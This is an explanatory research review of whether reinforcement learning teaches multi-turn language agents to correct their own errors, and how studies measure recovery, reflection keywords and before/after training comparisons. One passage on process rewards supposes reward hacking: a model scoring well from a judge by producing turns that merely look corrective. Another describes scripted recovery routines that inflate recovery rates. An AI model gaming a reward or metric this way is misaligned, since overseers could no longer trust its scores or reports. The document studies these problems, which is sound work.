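# Self-correction in multi-turn language and vision-language agents: whether reinforcement learning produces it and how it is measured

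## What counts as self-correction in an agent that acts over several turns

A system self-corrects when it repairs its own error through later reasoning and actions, without outside help. The term is common in research on large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from very large amounts of it, and vision-language models (VLMs), which also take images as input. Early studies looked at single answers. For example, a model worked a sum, reread its working, and kept or changed the result. Developers now use these models to build agents, which repeatedly choose an action and observe the result, so their mistakes affect the website, program or game they are working in.

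Some agents get better at recovering from bad situations after reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. The training may have taught them to correct themselves, but that conclusion depends on what counts as an error and as a repair, and on what information the agent had when it made the repair.

### The agent loop

An agent starts with a task in words, such as looking up a flight, and a first observation from its environment, such as a web browser, a desktop or a code interpreter. The agent produces reasoning, usually as text, and then takes an action, such as a click, a line of typing or a call to a software tool. The environment changes and returns a new observation, perhaps a screenshot or the tool's output, and the agent chooses its next action with all of this in its input. A turn is one action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations,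 reasoning and actions in one attempt.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models each turn as two random draws. The agent draws its next action from its policy, a probability distribution over actions given the whole history so far. The environment then draws the next observation, given that history and the action. The attempt ends when the agent finishes or runs out of turns, and a checker scores the result.

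A mistake in this loop stays in the history, which is part of the input to every later choice. It usually also changes the environment, so the agent cannot undo it just by thinking again. An error state is the situation an agent faces just after a mistake.

### Training by example and training by reward

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example outputs, often from experts, and train the model to give those outputs high probability. The training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the example output and π is the model's policy. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as imitation and say it shares a weakness with older imitation methods. The model learns what to do in the situations the examples cover, but after its own mistake it may face a situation they don't cover, where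 it is likely to make another. Developers can add examples that contain a mistake and its repair, though the model may then learn to imitate the appearance of a repair without fixing the mistake.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained, so they include its own mistakes and what it did next. This is the main reason to expect that reinforcement learning could produce self-correction where imitation does not.

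An outcome reward is a single score given at the end of an attempt, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. *SLEA-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a library of past experience, notes that this makes it hard to tell which actions contributed to the result. *TRACE* (2026) describes the usual form of outcome-reward training as giving every action in an attempt the same credit. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, works this way.

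Suppose an agent clicks the wrong field, corrects the mistake and finds the flight. An outcome reward gives the wrong click as much credit as the correction. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) lists this as a drawback of outcome rewards: trajectories that contain errors can still earn reward if the final answer is right. The reward therefore reinforces both the mistake and the correction, and the score doesn't distinguish learning to recover from mistakes from learning to make a mistake and then recover. Some set-ups reduce this problem by discounting, which shrinks the reward for each turn between an action and the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first action of a successful five-turn attempt receives about 0.81 of the final reward. If a mistake and its correction stretch the attempt to nine turns, the first action receives about 0.66. The agent is still rewarded for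 correcting the mistake, but it earns more by avoiding it.

A step reward, or process reward, scores individual turns. The score may come from a fixed rule, a model trained to grade steps, or a general language model acting as judge. Several systems covered by *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit, use a general language model as judge. According to *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), outcome rewards are simple and scale well but ignore the reasoning along the way. Process rewards guide that reasoning more closely, but they take more design work and computing and are open to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. If a judge rewarded turns because they looked corrective, a model could easily score well without correcting anything.

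### Onset, recognition and recovery

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps define most of the terms. An agent is looking up a flight on Delta Air Lines' website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site and resumes the query.

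Error onset is the step at which the error first occurs, here step 3, even though the damage only becomes clear a step later. Recognition is the earliest step at which the agent shows it has identified the error, by acknowledging it in words or acting to fix it. This is judged only from the record and implies nothing about what the agent experiences. Recovery is the earliest step at which the mistake, or the obstacle it created, is gone from the observed state, judged by a criterion that annotators set for that error. In the flight search, recognition came two steps after onset, and recovery three steps after that.

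The recovery rate is the share of errors, or of attempts that begin in an error state, that end in repair. It is undefined for an agent that never makes an error, and otherwise depends on how errors are counted. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts at a repair as part of the same error, but count a recurrence after a verified repair as a new one. An agent that makes an error, fixes it, then makes the same error and fixes it again therefore scores two recoveries out of two.

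An agent can recover from an error without visibly recognizing it. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new. The loop ends when the agent takes the ordinary next step of picking the right product, and the record shows no diagnosis of the loop. In ReInBench, their collection of annotated trajectories, 172 of 725 recoveries had no observable point of recognition. Counting phrases such as "that was a mistake" would miss cases like these, and would include agents that announce a mistake but fail to fix it.

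### Repairing forward, going back, and finishing the task

An agent in an error state can continue towards the goal from where it is, or it can first restore the environment as it was before. Continuing may be enough if the agent typed in the wrong box, but if it overwrote a file, it needs to recover the old version.

Authors define "recovery" differently. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses "reflection" for continuing from the wrong state and "recovery" only for when the agent itself restores an earlier, intact state. It excludes rollback performed from outside the agent, such as resetting the whole environment and replaying the earlier actions, which production websites and operating systems often do not permit. Duan and colleagues count either a successful rollback or a valid alternative path as recovery. Recovery rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable,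 even for agents doing similar work on a computer.

A matching screenshot doesn't prove that an agent has restored the state before its mistake, because the screen can look exactly the same while a hidden configuration file has changed. Bang and colleagues propose a behavioural test, in which a restored state matches the original if the same subsequent actions lead to the same outcomes from both. They also check that the visible screens match.

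Repairing an error is also different from completing the task. At step 8 of the flight search, the agent had recovered but had not yet found a flight, and something else could still go wrong. The reverse also happens. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a directory as instructed but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A simple check on the directory would record a success despite the unrepaired error. Task success rates are therefore a poor substitute for measures of self-correction, although they are much easier to obtain.

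### Correction without outside information

The best-known negative result in this field concerns models that had only their own reasoning to go on. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named this setting intrinsic self-correction. The researchers prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again using that feedback, for up to two rounds. For comparison, they ran a version with oracle labels, stopping the revision as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

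| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Revision helped only when an oracle used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the models' inability to judge reliably whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On a multiple-choice test, the oracle also eliminates an option each time it marks an answer wrong.

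They found a second problem that also applies to agents. Revision uses extra model calls, which can improve accuracy even without correction, so an improvement after several tries may come entirely from the extra calls. With nine responses per problem, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

That result comes from 2023 models and is now historical, but it shaped later work. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that models could improve their answers when given reliable feedback, but had difficulty producing such feedback on their own answers. In the work it reviewed, self-correction with feedback from prompted models succeeded only on tasks unusually well suited to it. Self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, and large-scale fine-tuning could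 also make it work.

An agent's normal interaction with its environment can reveal its mistakes. A faulty program returns an error message, and a click on the wrong link loads the wrong page, so the agent does not have to find the flaw by rereading its own reasoning. A repair that uses this feedback still counts as self-correction, but one that uses a hint from a person or a critique from a separate program does not.

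The environment gives much less direct feedback than an oracle, though. The oracle in Huang and colleagues' experiment indicated whether the final answer was right, which kept the model from revising right answers. A screenshot with "SEA" in the address bar contains evidence of a mistake but doesn't label it as one. Some errors leave even less evidence. If an agent selects a product that breaks one of the user's conditions, the product's page still loads normally. Self-correction in an agent therefore depends on whether it notices the evidence in an observation, connects it to something it did earlier, and chooses an action that corrects the mistake, rather than on whether it can judge its reasoning unaided. This gives reinforcement learning more to train, since a reward can strengthen particular responses to particular observations.

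### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

Whatever the source of the feedback, revision can do harm as well as good, and some simple accounting shows how much of each a given result involves. Let A be the share of answers that are right before revision. Revision fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Afterwards, the right answers are those that were right and survived, A(1 − s), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − A)c. Subtracting the original A gives

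change in accuracy = (1 − A)c − As

so revision helps only when (1 − A)c is greater than As.

If 80% of first answers are right (A = 0.8), and revision fixes 30% of the wrong ones (c = 0.3) and spoils 10% of the right ones (s = 0.1), then out of 100 answers, revision fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78% because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, even though a wrong answer is three times as likely to be fixed as a right one is to be spoiled.

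*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives this identity and shows how quickly the required ratio of fixing to spoiling rises with starting accuracy. Accuracy improves only if c/s, the fixing rate divided by the spoiling rate, exceeds A/(1 − A), where A is the starting accuracy. At a starting accuracy of 75%, the fixing rate has to be more than 3 times the spoiling rate, and at 95%, more than 19 times. An agent that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

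Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently arrived at the same threshold by modelling each answer as moving between two states, correct and incorrect. If c and s stay constant across rounds, accuracy moves towards c/(c + s), which is 75% with the numbers above. An agent that starts at 80% falls towards that level, and one that starts at 60% rises towards it. Constant rates are a strong assumption, since the errors that survive one round are presumably harder to correct.

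Newer models do not always become more accurate when they revise their answers. In Liu and Meng's tests of repeated revision on mathematics and reasoning questions, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to verify before revising, the rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and its accuracy went from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2.

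Accuracy before and after a round of self-correction gives only the net change, not how many answers the model fixed or spoiled. Reitich re-examined Huang and colleagues' sample of 200 GSM8K problems, on which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model could have fixed anywhere from zero to nine of them and spoiled between 8 and 17 others. In the oracle version, the total rose to 195. That procedure left correct answers unchanged, so the model must have fixed exactly four.

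An agent's trajectory rarely contains two finished answers to compare, except in programming, where the same unit tests can score the code after every turn. But an agent that revisits a step can still repair a bad one or undo a good one, and most of a competent agent's steps are good. The recovery rate measures only the repair of bad steps (c) and omits what happens to good ones (s). More information does not always help an agent preserve good work. When Reitich gave a model another model's material while it revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, the number it broke rose from 28 to 100.

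### What a claim of learned self-correction has to show

Saying that reinforcement learning taught an agent to correct itself involves three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as if it proved the others.

An agent has improved at self-correction only if it repairs a larger share of its errors than before. An agent that repairs twenty of its forty errors makes more repairs than one that repairs eight of ten, but it is worse at repair because it fixes 50% of its errors rather than 80%. The repair rate needs a stated denominator and, ideally, a count of the good steps the agent undid. Without that count, an agent that second-guesses everything can appear to have improved.

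Showing that training improves self-correction also requires ruling out other explanations. A trained model makes different choices than it did before training, so it ends up in different error states, which may be easier to recover from. Comparing the two models' ordinary trajectories therefore can't separate better recovery from easier errors. Zhu and colleagues address this by starting both models from identical states. Even then, if the comparison model never saw the demonstrations used in an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning, the difference may come from those demonstrations rather than from reinforcement learning.

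The repair also has to depend on the error. An agent might learn a routine, such as going back a page and trying again, that fixes many kinds of failure regardless of what went wrong. This scripted recovery can produce a high recovery rate. One way to look for it is to change the information about the error and see whether the agent recovers less often. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) reports such a test on a model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. The model recovered from 85.3% of failures with feedback matched to the failure and 86.1% with feedback written for a different one.

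## Counting corrections and reflective words during training

The idea that reinforcement learning produces self-correction by itself became widely known in January 2025 through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DeepSeek trained one of its models, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning right after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning, and used fixed rules to reward right answers and the required format. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's responses grew longer and its scores rose during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company also reported an "aha moment", when the model became able to reconsider what it had already written.

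*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "aha moment". The phrase mainly refers to a sudden acquisition of complex reasoning behaviour during training, but it can also refer to the model's own words, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." A single transcript is enough to show that a model wrote those words, but a claim about sudden acquisition needs measurements throughout training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the DeepSeek team later reduced the anthropomorphizing in its descriptions after comments from peer reviewers.

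### Repairs by models that run code

R1-Zero could reconsider only its own text. Other researchers soon reported similar behaviour in models that write a program partway through a solution, receive its output or an error message, and continue. These models are simple agents because they can act on the result of each run.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, with no bonus for working code. In their main example, the model's program called an undefined function, "greedy", and the interpreter returned an error. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a version that ran. Feng and colleagues call this ability emergent because the training data had no explicit examples of code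 self-correction.

The example shows that the trained model can repair a crash, but not how often it does so or whether it could do so before reinforcement learning. During training, the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%, the average number of lines of code grew almost fivefold, and the number of correct pieces of code on the test problems went from about 1,000 to 5,000. A model could raise all three by writing more code, without repairing anything. The closest measure to repair was how often the last piece of code in a response ran. This stayed close to 100% when the final answer was right, but fell during training when the final answer was wrong. That decline doesn't fit a general improvement in repair, though the problems the model still failed may have been harder.

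Before reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned ReTool's model on long worked solutions in which code and its output replaced some of the hand calculation. A response they print from before reinforcement learning includes "Wait, no. Let me recompute each equation properly." The model therefore already wrote that it was correcting its mathematics, even if no example had shown it how to fix a program.

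*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) avoided this complication by starting from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. In the first 100 training steps of one run, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and the share of programs that ran without an error also rose. The second increase is evidence that the model made fewer mistakes, but not that it corrected them.

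Li and colleagues illustrate repair with a program for evaluating a polynomial, which failed because of an indexing mistake and which the model rewrote successfully after reading the error message. By default, however, they let the model run code only once per response, so it could not have tested a repair during most of the reported training. Allowing two runs increased average accuracy by about 2%, although the model could use the second run for a new calculation as well as for a repair. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code would not run, but this did not improve performance, and they suspect that it encouraged the model to write overly simple programs.

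In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to counting the behaviour itself. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a range of reasoning and planning tasks, with up to eight program runs per attempt. In one attempt at a block-stacking puzzle, the model's first search program ran out of time. The model switched to a more efficient method, found a solution, and wrote another program to check it. To detect such checks, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the current and preceding turns and asked whether the code was trying to validate an earlier answer. The share of attempts with such a check rose substantially after training with GRPO.

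Classifying code by its purpose is better than looking for particular words. But this method counts checks that confirm a right answer the same as checks that catch a mistake, so the increase doesn't show that the model corrected more errors. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 6,500 successful trajectories from GPT-4o, having deliberately increased the share in which GPT-4o refined its code or changed strategy. When they skipped this stage, reinforcement learning brought little improvement, so it probably strengthened behaviour that the examples had already introduced.

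### Gradual change and reflection before training

If a model gained an ability suddenly, its training record should show a jump. Xie and colleagues looked for one while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They tracked how often selected words appeared over the first 1,800 steps. "Check", "verify", "let's" and "yet" slowly became more common, and none of the tracked words jumped in frequency. The model was already reflecting on its work and exploring alternatives by step 10. They concluded that the training process probably has no sudden aha moment.

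The slow rise is evidence against a sudden change, but training may still have caused it. A simpler explanation to rule out first is that responses got longer. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average response grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens (words and word fragments). A response four times as long will contain about four times as many uses of "check" even if the model's choice of words is the same. Counts per response therefore need to be adjusted for length.

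The early appearance of reflection also suggests that the starting model could already do it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, cite a replication by Liu and colleagues that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before any reinforcement learning. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in more detail in *From Emergence to Control*. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B produced reflective language in about 0.6% of cases. When it was given a fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut off just before a reflective word such as "wait", it produced its own reflection in 18.6% of cases.

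The fine-tuned model reflected in almost 100% of cases, so further training clearly made reflection much more frequent. But that model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had learned by imitating R1's outputs, so the gap between 0.6% and almost 100% doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning on it. The 18.6% could also come from matching style, because a pretrained model continues text in the style it is given, and the inserted reasoning came from a model whose outputs constantly include "wait". The result shows that the pretrained model can produce reflective language in a suitable context, but not that it can detect errors in its reasoning.

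### How keyword counting works and why it misleads

Most of these frequencies depend on keywords. The procedure in *From Emergence to Control* is typical:

1. Choose a list of words and phrases. This one has 17 entries, including "wait", "recheck", "reconsider", "try again" and "think again", with some alternative spellings.
2. Generate responses to a fixed set of problems.
3. Mark a response as reflective if it contains at least one entry.
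4. Report the share of marked responses, and compare it between models or stages of training.

Counting reflective words is easy and repeatable, but the result can depend on a single word. In the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the detected reflections. The count would therefore miss self-corrections phrased in different words, and would include a response about how long passengers wait for a bus.

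Even when "wait" introduces a second look, a keyword count doesn't separate responses to a problem from repeated checks of a correct answer. In one example, a model converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates tries to divide by zero, writes "Wait, division by zero?" and changes its approach. After reaching the right answer, it writes "wait" twice more while checking that answer again.

A reflective word also doesn't reliably predict a better answer. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than responses without that word, while those containing "recheck" or "reevaluate" scored lower. The unhyphenated spelling almost never appeared, so its result rests on very few responses, and the difference between the two spellings is poor evidence about reasoning.

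Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, examined this more carefully by measuring the probability that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B assigned to "Wait" at the start of each new paragraph. It averaged 15.4% in responses that ended with a right answer and 25.8% in those that ended with a wrong one. Hard problems could lead to both more uses of "Wait" and more wrong answers, so this difference doesn't show that the word does harm. When they prevented the model from using a group of words associated with wrong answers, including "wait", its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, which suggests that such words can still be useful.

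They also compared this model, which learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning. To follow each model's progress, they cut its reasoning off at successive points, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the right one. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s before its largest jump in that probability, but a "wait" was about four times as likely to come shortly before a large increase in the other model. Imitation therefore taught s1.1-32B to use the word more often but to less effect. A rising keyword count during reinforcement learning could hide the same problem.

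### Comparing successive answers

A better measure is whether the answer changed, regardless of the wording. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to eight reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters, some trained by reinforcement learning and others by imitation. The study collected 3,427 responses from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model identified the lines where each response reached a candidate answer, and a program marked each candidate right or wrong. Human checkers accepted 94% of the extracted candidates in a sample.

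They counted the text between two successive candidate answers as one reflection. A reflection was confirmatory if a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same, and corrective if a wrong answer became right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

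These figures are much better evidence than a count of "wait", but the 2% is not a recovery rate, because its denominator includes every time a model rechecked an answer that was already right. Another of their experiments gives a more useful comparison. Stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first candidate answer lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The error rate was thus 19.1% with early stopping and 15.3% without it, so continuing removed about a fifth of the errors. Some of that difference may come from the detector stopping the model in the wrong place. Still, reflection helped this model more than one would expect from the 2% figure.

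Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers contributed 7.7 percentage points to the gain in accuracy, and later reflection contributed 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the contributions were 4.6 and 0.3 percentage points. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt rather than later reflection.

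The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain, because better first answers leave fewer errors to repair. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of first answers were wrong before training and reflection raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, repairing a net one in 20 wrong answers. If training cuts the share of wrong first answers to 32.3% and reflection then adds 2.1 points, it repairs a net one in 15 or so. The accuracy gain from reflection is almost the same even though the model has become noticeably better at repair.

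The method also misses corrections made before the first candidate answer. In the polar-coordinates example, the model identified the division by zero before it had an answer, so this analysis would count the correction as part of the first try. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from models correcting mistakes before they reach an answer.

Training on examples of successful correction did not help much either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on sets of solutions, varying the share that changed a wrong answer to a right one from none to all. Across these sets, the chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%. For Llama 3.1-8B, it was 5.0% when none of the examples contained a correction and 5.3% when all of them did.

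### How often a change of approach helps

Comparing answers can't detect when a model abandons a failing method before reaching any answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B. They tested the smallest model on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to free a car, and the other two on mathematics only. Every 50 training steps, they saved a copy of the model and collected eight responses to each problem at each of four levels of randomness. This produced more than a million responses.

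GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained a shift, meaning that the model dropped one line of reasoning for another. GPT-4o agreed well with human judges, but a response could count only if it first passed a filter for verbal cues, so changes of approach without such cues were not counted. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of responses and did not become more frequent with training. The table compares accuracy with and without shifts.

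| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that, overall, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct in 2.57% of responses with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. This comparison is misleading because about five in six of the responses with a shift came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. The mathematics results are more informative, and they also show lower accuracy in responses with a shift.

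This is partly because harder problems cause both more shifts and more failures. Comparing responses to the same problem shrinks the smallest model's gap in mathematics from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifting does harm. A model is more likely to change course when a response is already going badly, and we can't tell from the analysis what would have happened if it had carried on.

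They also defined a stricter "aha" event for a given problem and stage of training. It requires that earlier versions of the model usually failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and that responses with a shift are now more accurate than responses overall. Only 1.79% of samples met this definition. This result is good evidence that helpful shifts were rare in these models, but reinforcement learning had taught them little. The smallest model's mathematics score rose from 31% to 35%, and its Rush Hour score barely moved from zero. Longer or more successful training might have a different effect.

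Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do it unprompted. In a second pass, the researchers added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and a request to think step by step. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 of its wrong answers (23%) and changed 23,500 of its right answers to wrong ones (also 23%). When these rates are equal, revision raises accuracy only if more than half of the first answers are wrong, and here two-thirds were.

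### From single answers to agents

DeepSeek's aha moment and the results of Xie, Kang, Hwang, d'Aliberti and their colleagues all concern models reasoning alone towards a single answer. These models' low rates of correction may not apply to an agent, which can learn about a mistake from its environment. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro leave multi-turn interaction as an open question.

The models in ReTool, ToRL and R1-Code-Interpreter do receive such feedback, but a code interpreter makes crashes easy to fix. It reports the crash, often with its cause, and the model can usually write another program without having to undo anything. Success at fixing crashes is therefore weak evidence that a model can correct errors that are hard to undo or that produce no message, as when a program runs without crashing but calculates the wrong thing.

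The lessons about counting are easier to apply elsewhere. A record of an agent's training can show that it sometimes corrects itself and how often, but on its own it can't show that the corrections improved the results or that reinforcement learning caused them. To test whether reinforcement learning caused a coding agent's corrections, researchers could give the same crashed programs to the versions of the model from just before and just after that training.

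## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from the same states

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for agents. They trained the open model Qwen3-4B with GRPO and an outcome reward, then put the original and trained models in identical situations. In ordinary situations, the trained model's actions were slightly worse on average than the original's. Just after a mistake, they were usually better.

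The comparison model was the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, so demonstrations can't explain the difference. This is some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning changes what an agent does after an error, but it is harder to tell whether the change amounts to self-correction.

### Giving both models the same history

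The two models would soon reach different states if each worked from the start, so Zhu and colleagues saved states from partway through attempts, each with its full history, and gave every state to both models. Half of the states came from each model's attempts, so each model continued its own work half the time and the other model's work the other half.

A model chooses its actions partly at random, so a single action is a poor guide to its ability. At each state, the researchers sampled 16 actions from each model, scored them all and compared the two models' average scores. Most agent tasks have no reliable way to score a single action, so the researchers used two tasks that do.

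In FrozenLake, the agent has up to 70 moves to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The same move from the same square always has the same result, so a program can work backwards from the goal and calculate the exact value of every move. This value, Q*(s, a), is the reward the agent would earn by taking action a in state s and then playing perfectly for its remaining turns, with a discount factor of 0.95. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a move that leaves the agent five moves away is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and one that leaves it seven moves away is worth about 0.70. Because the calculation assumes perfect play afterwards, the agent's later mistakes don't affect the value of a move.

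In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a complete program each turn, reads the unit test results and revises the program, for up to 10 turns. Each action's score is the share of tests the program passes. This is a rougher measure because a program can pass fewer tests than the previous one and still be closer to a correct method. An agent that uses a turn to experiment also scores lower for it.

### Ordinary states and error states

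Zhu and colleagues created error states by making ordinary states worse. In FrozenLake, they picked a random point in an attempt, made a random move, and kept the new state if the agent was further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, modify the program, and kept the modified program if it passed fewer tests. They then repeated the comparison on these error states, and also let both models continue from the same ones to the end of the task.

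| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states where the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The reversal is large and appears in two quite different tasks. It is also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that recovery improved because training made the model better at everything, since a general improvement would have appeared in ordinary states too.

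A third test used errors that the models had made themselves. The researchers collected 191 histories containing a failed tool call from BFCL, a benchmark of tool-calling tasks. The original model produced 100 of them and the trained model 91. Each model then took one action from each history. The trained model corrected the call in 79 cases (41.4%) and the original in 52 (27.2%). In the paper's example, the trained model removes an argument that the tool doesn't support instead of repeating the faulty call. The pooled result doesn't separate how a model responds to its own errors from how it responds to the other model's, but the errors and error messages were real.

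The trained model's actions were worse than the original model's in early turns and better in later ones. Attempts still running in later turns haven't succeeded yet, so late states probably follow more mistakes. The trained model's advantage in later turns may therefore be the same advantage it has after errors.

### Limiting the number of turns

If a trained agent's advantage comes from recovering from mistakes, it should lose that advantage when it has no time to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each may last at most T turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the measure to separate the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of longer ones. A larger T lets the agent do more within one attempt, including repairing its mistakes.

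To estimate it, researchers run n attempts at a task with turn limit T and count the successes, c. Then

Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all K chosen attempts are failures. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed and K is 3, there are 56 ways to choose three failures out of 120 ways to choose any three attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

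The table gives the percentage of FrozenLake tasks that each version of Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts.

| Turn limit | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | −1.6 |
| 50% of 70 | 49.1 | 55.1 | +6.0 |
| 75% of 70 | 58.7 | 68.1 | +9.4 |
| 100% of 70 | 61.6 | 72.4 | +10.8 |

With about 18 turns, the trained model has no advantage. Some grids can't be crossed in so few moves, but judging by the shortest paths, both models scored well below the maximum possible. In DeepCoder-MT, every problem can be solved with a single submission, yet at a quarter of the full turn limit the trained model scored 29.2%, compared with 34.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. The gap at the same limit was wider for the larger Qwen3-8B, which scored 31.5% after training and 42.8% before.

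This pattern fits an agent that has learned to recover, but also one that has only become slower. GRPO's outcome reward was the same for a success after 15 turns as for one after 65, so training did not reward finishing sooner. The prompt may also have played a part, because it included the turn limit. That limit was always 70 during the FrozenLake agent's training, so the agent had never seen a limit of 18.

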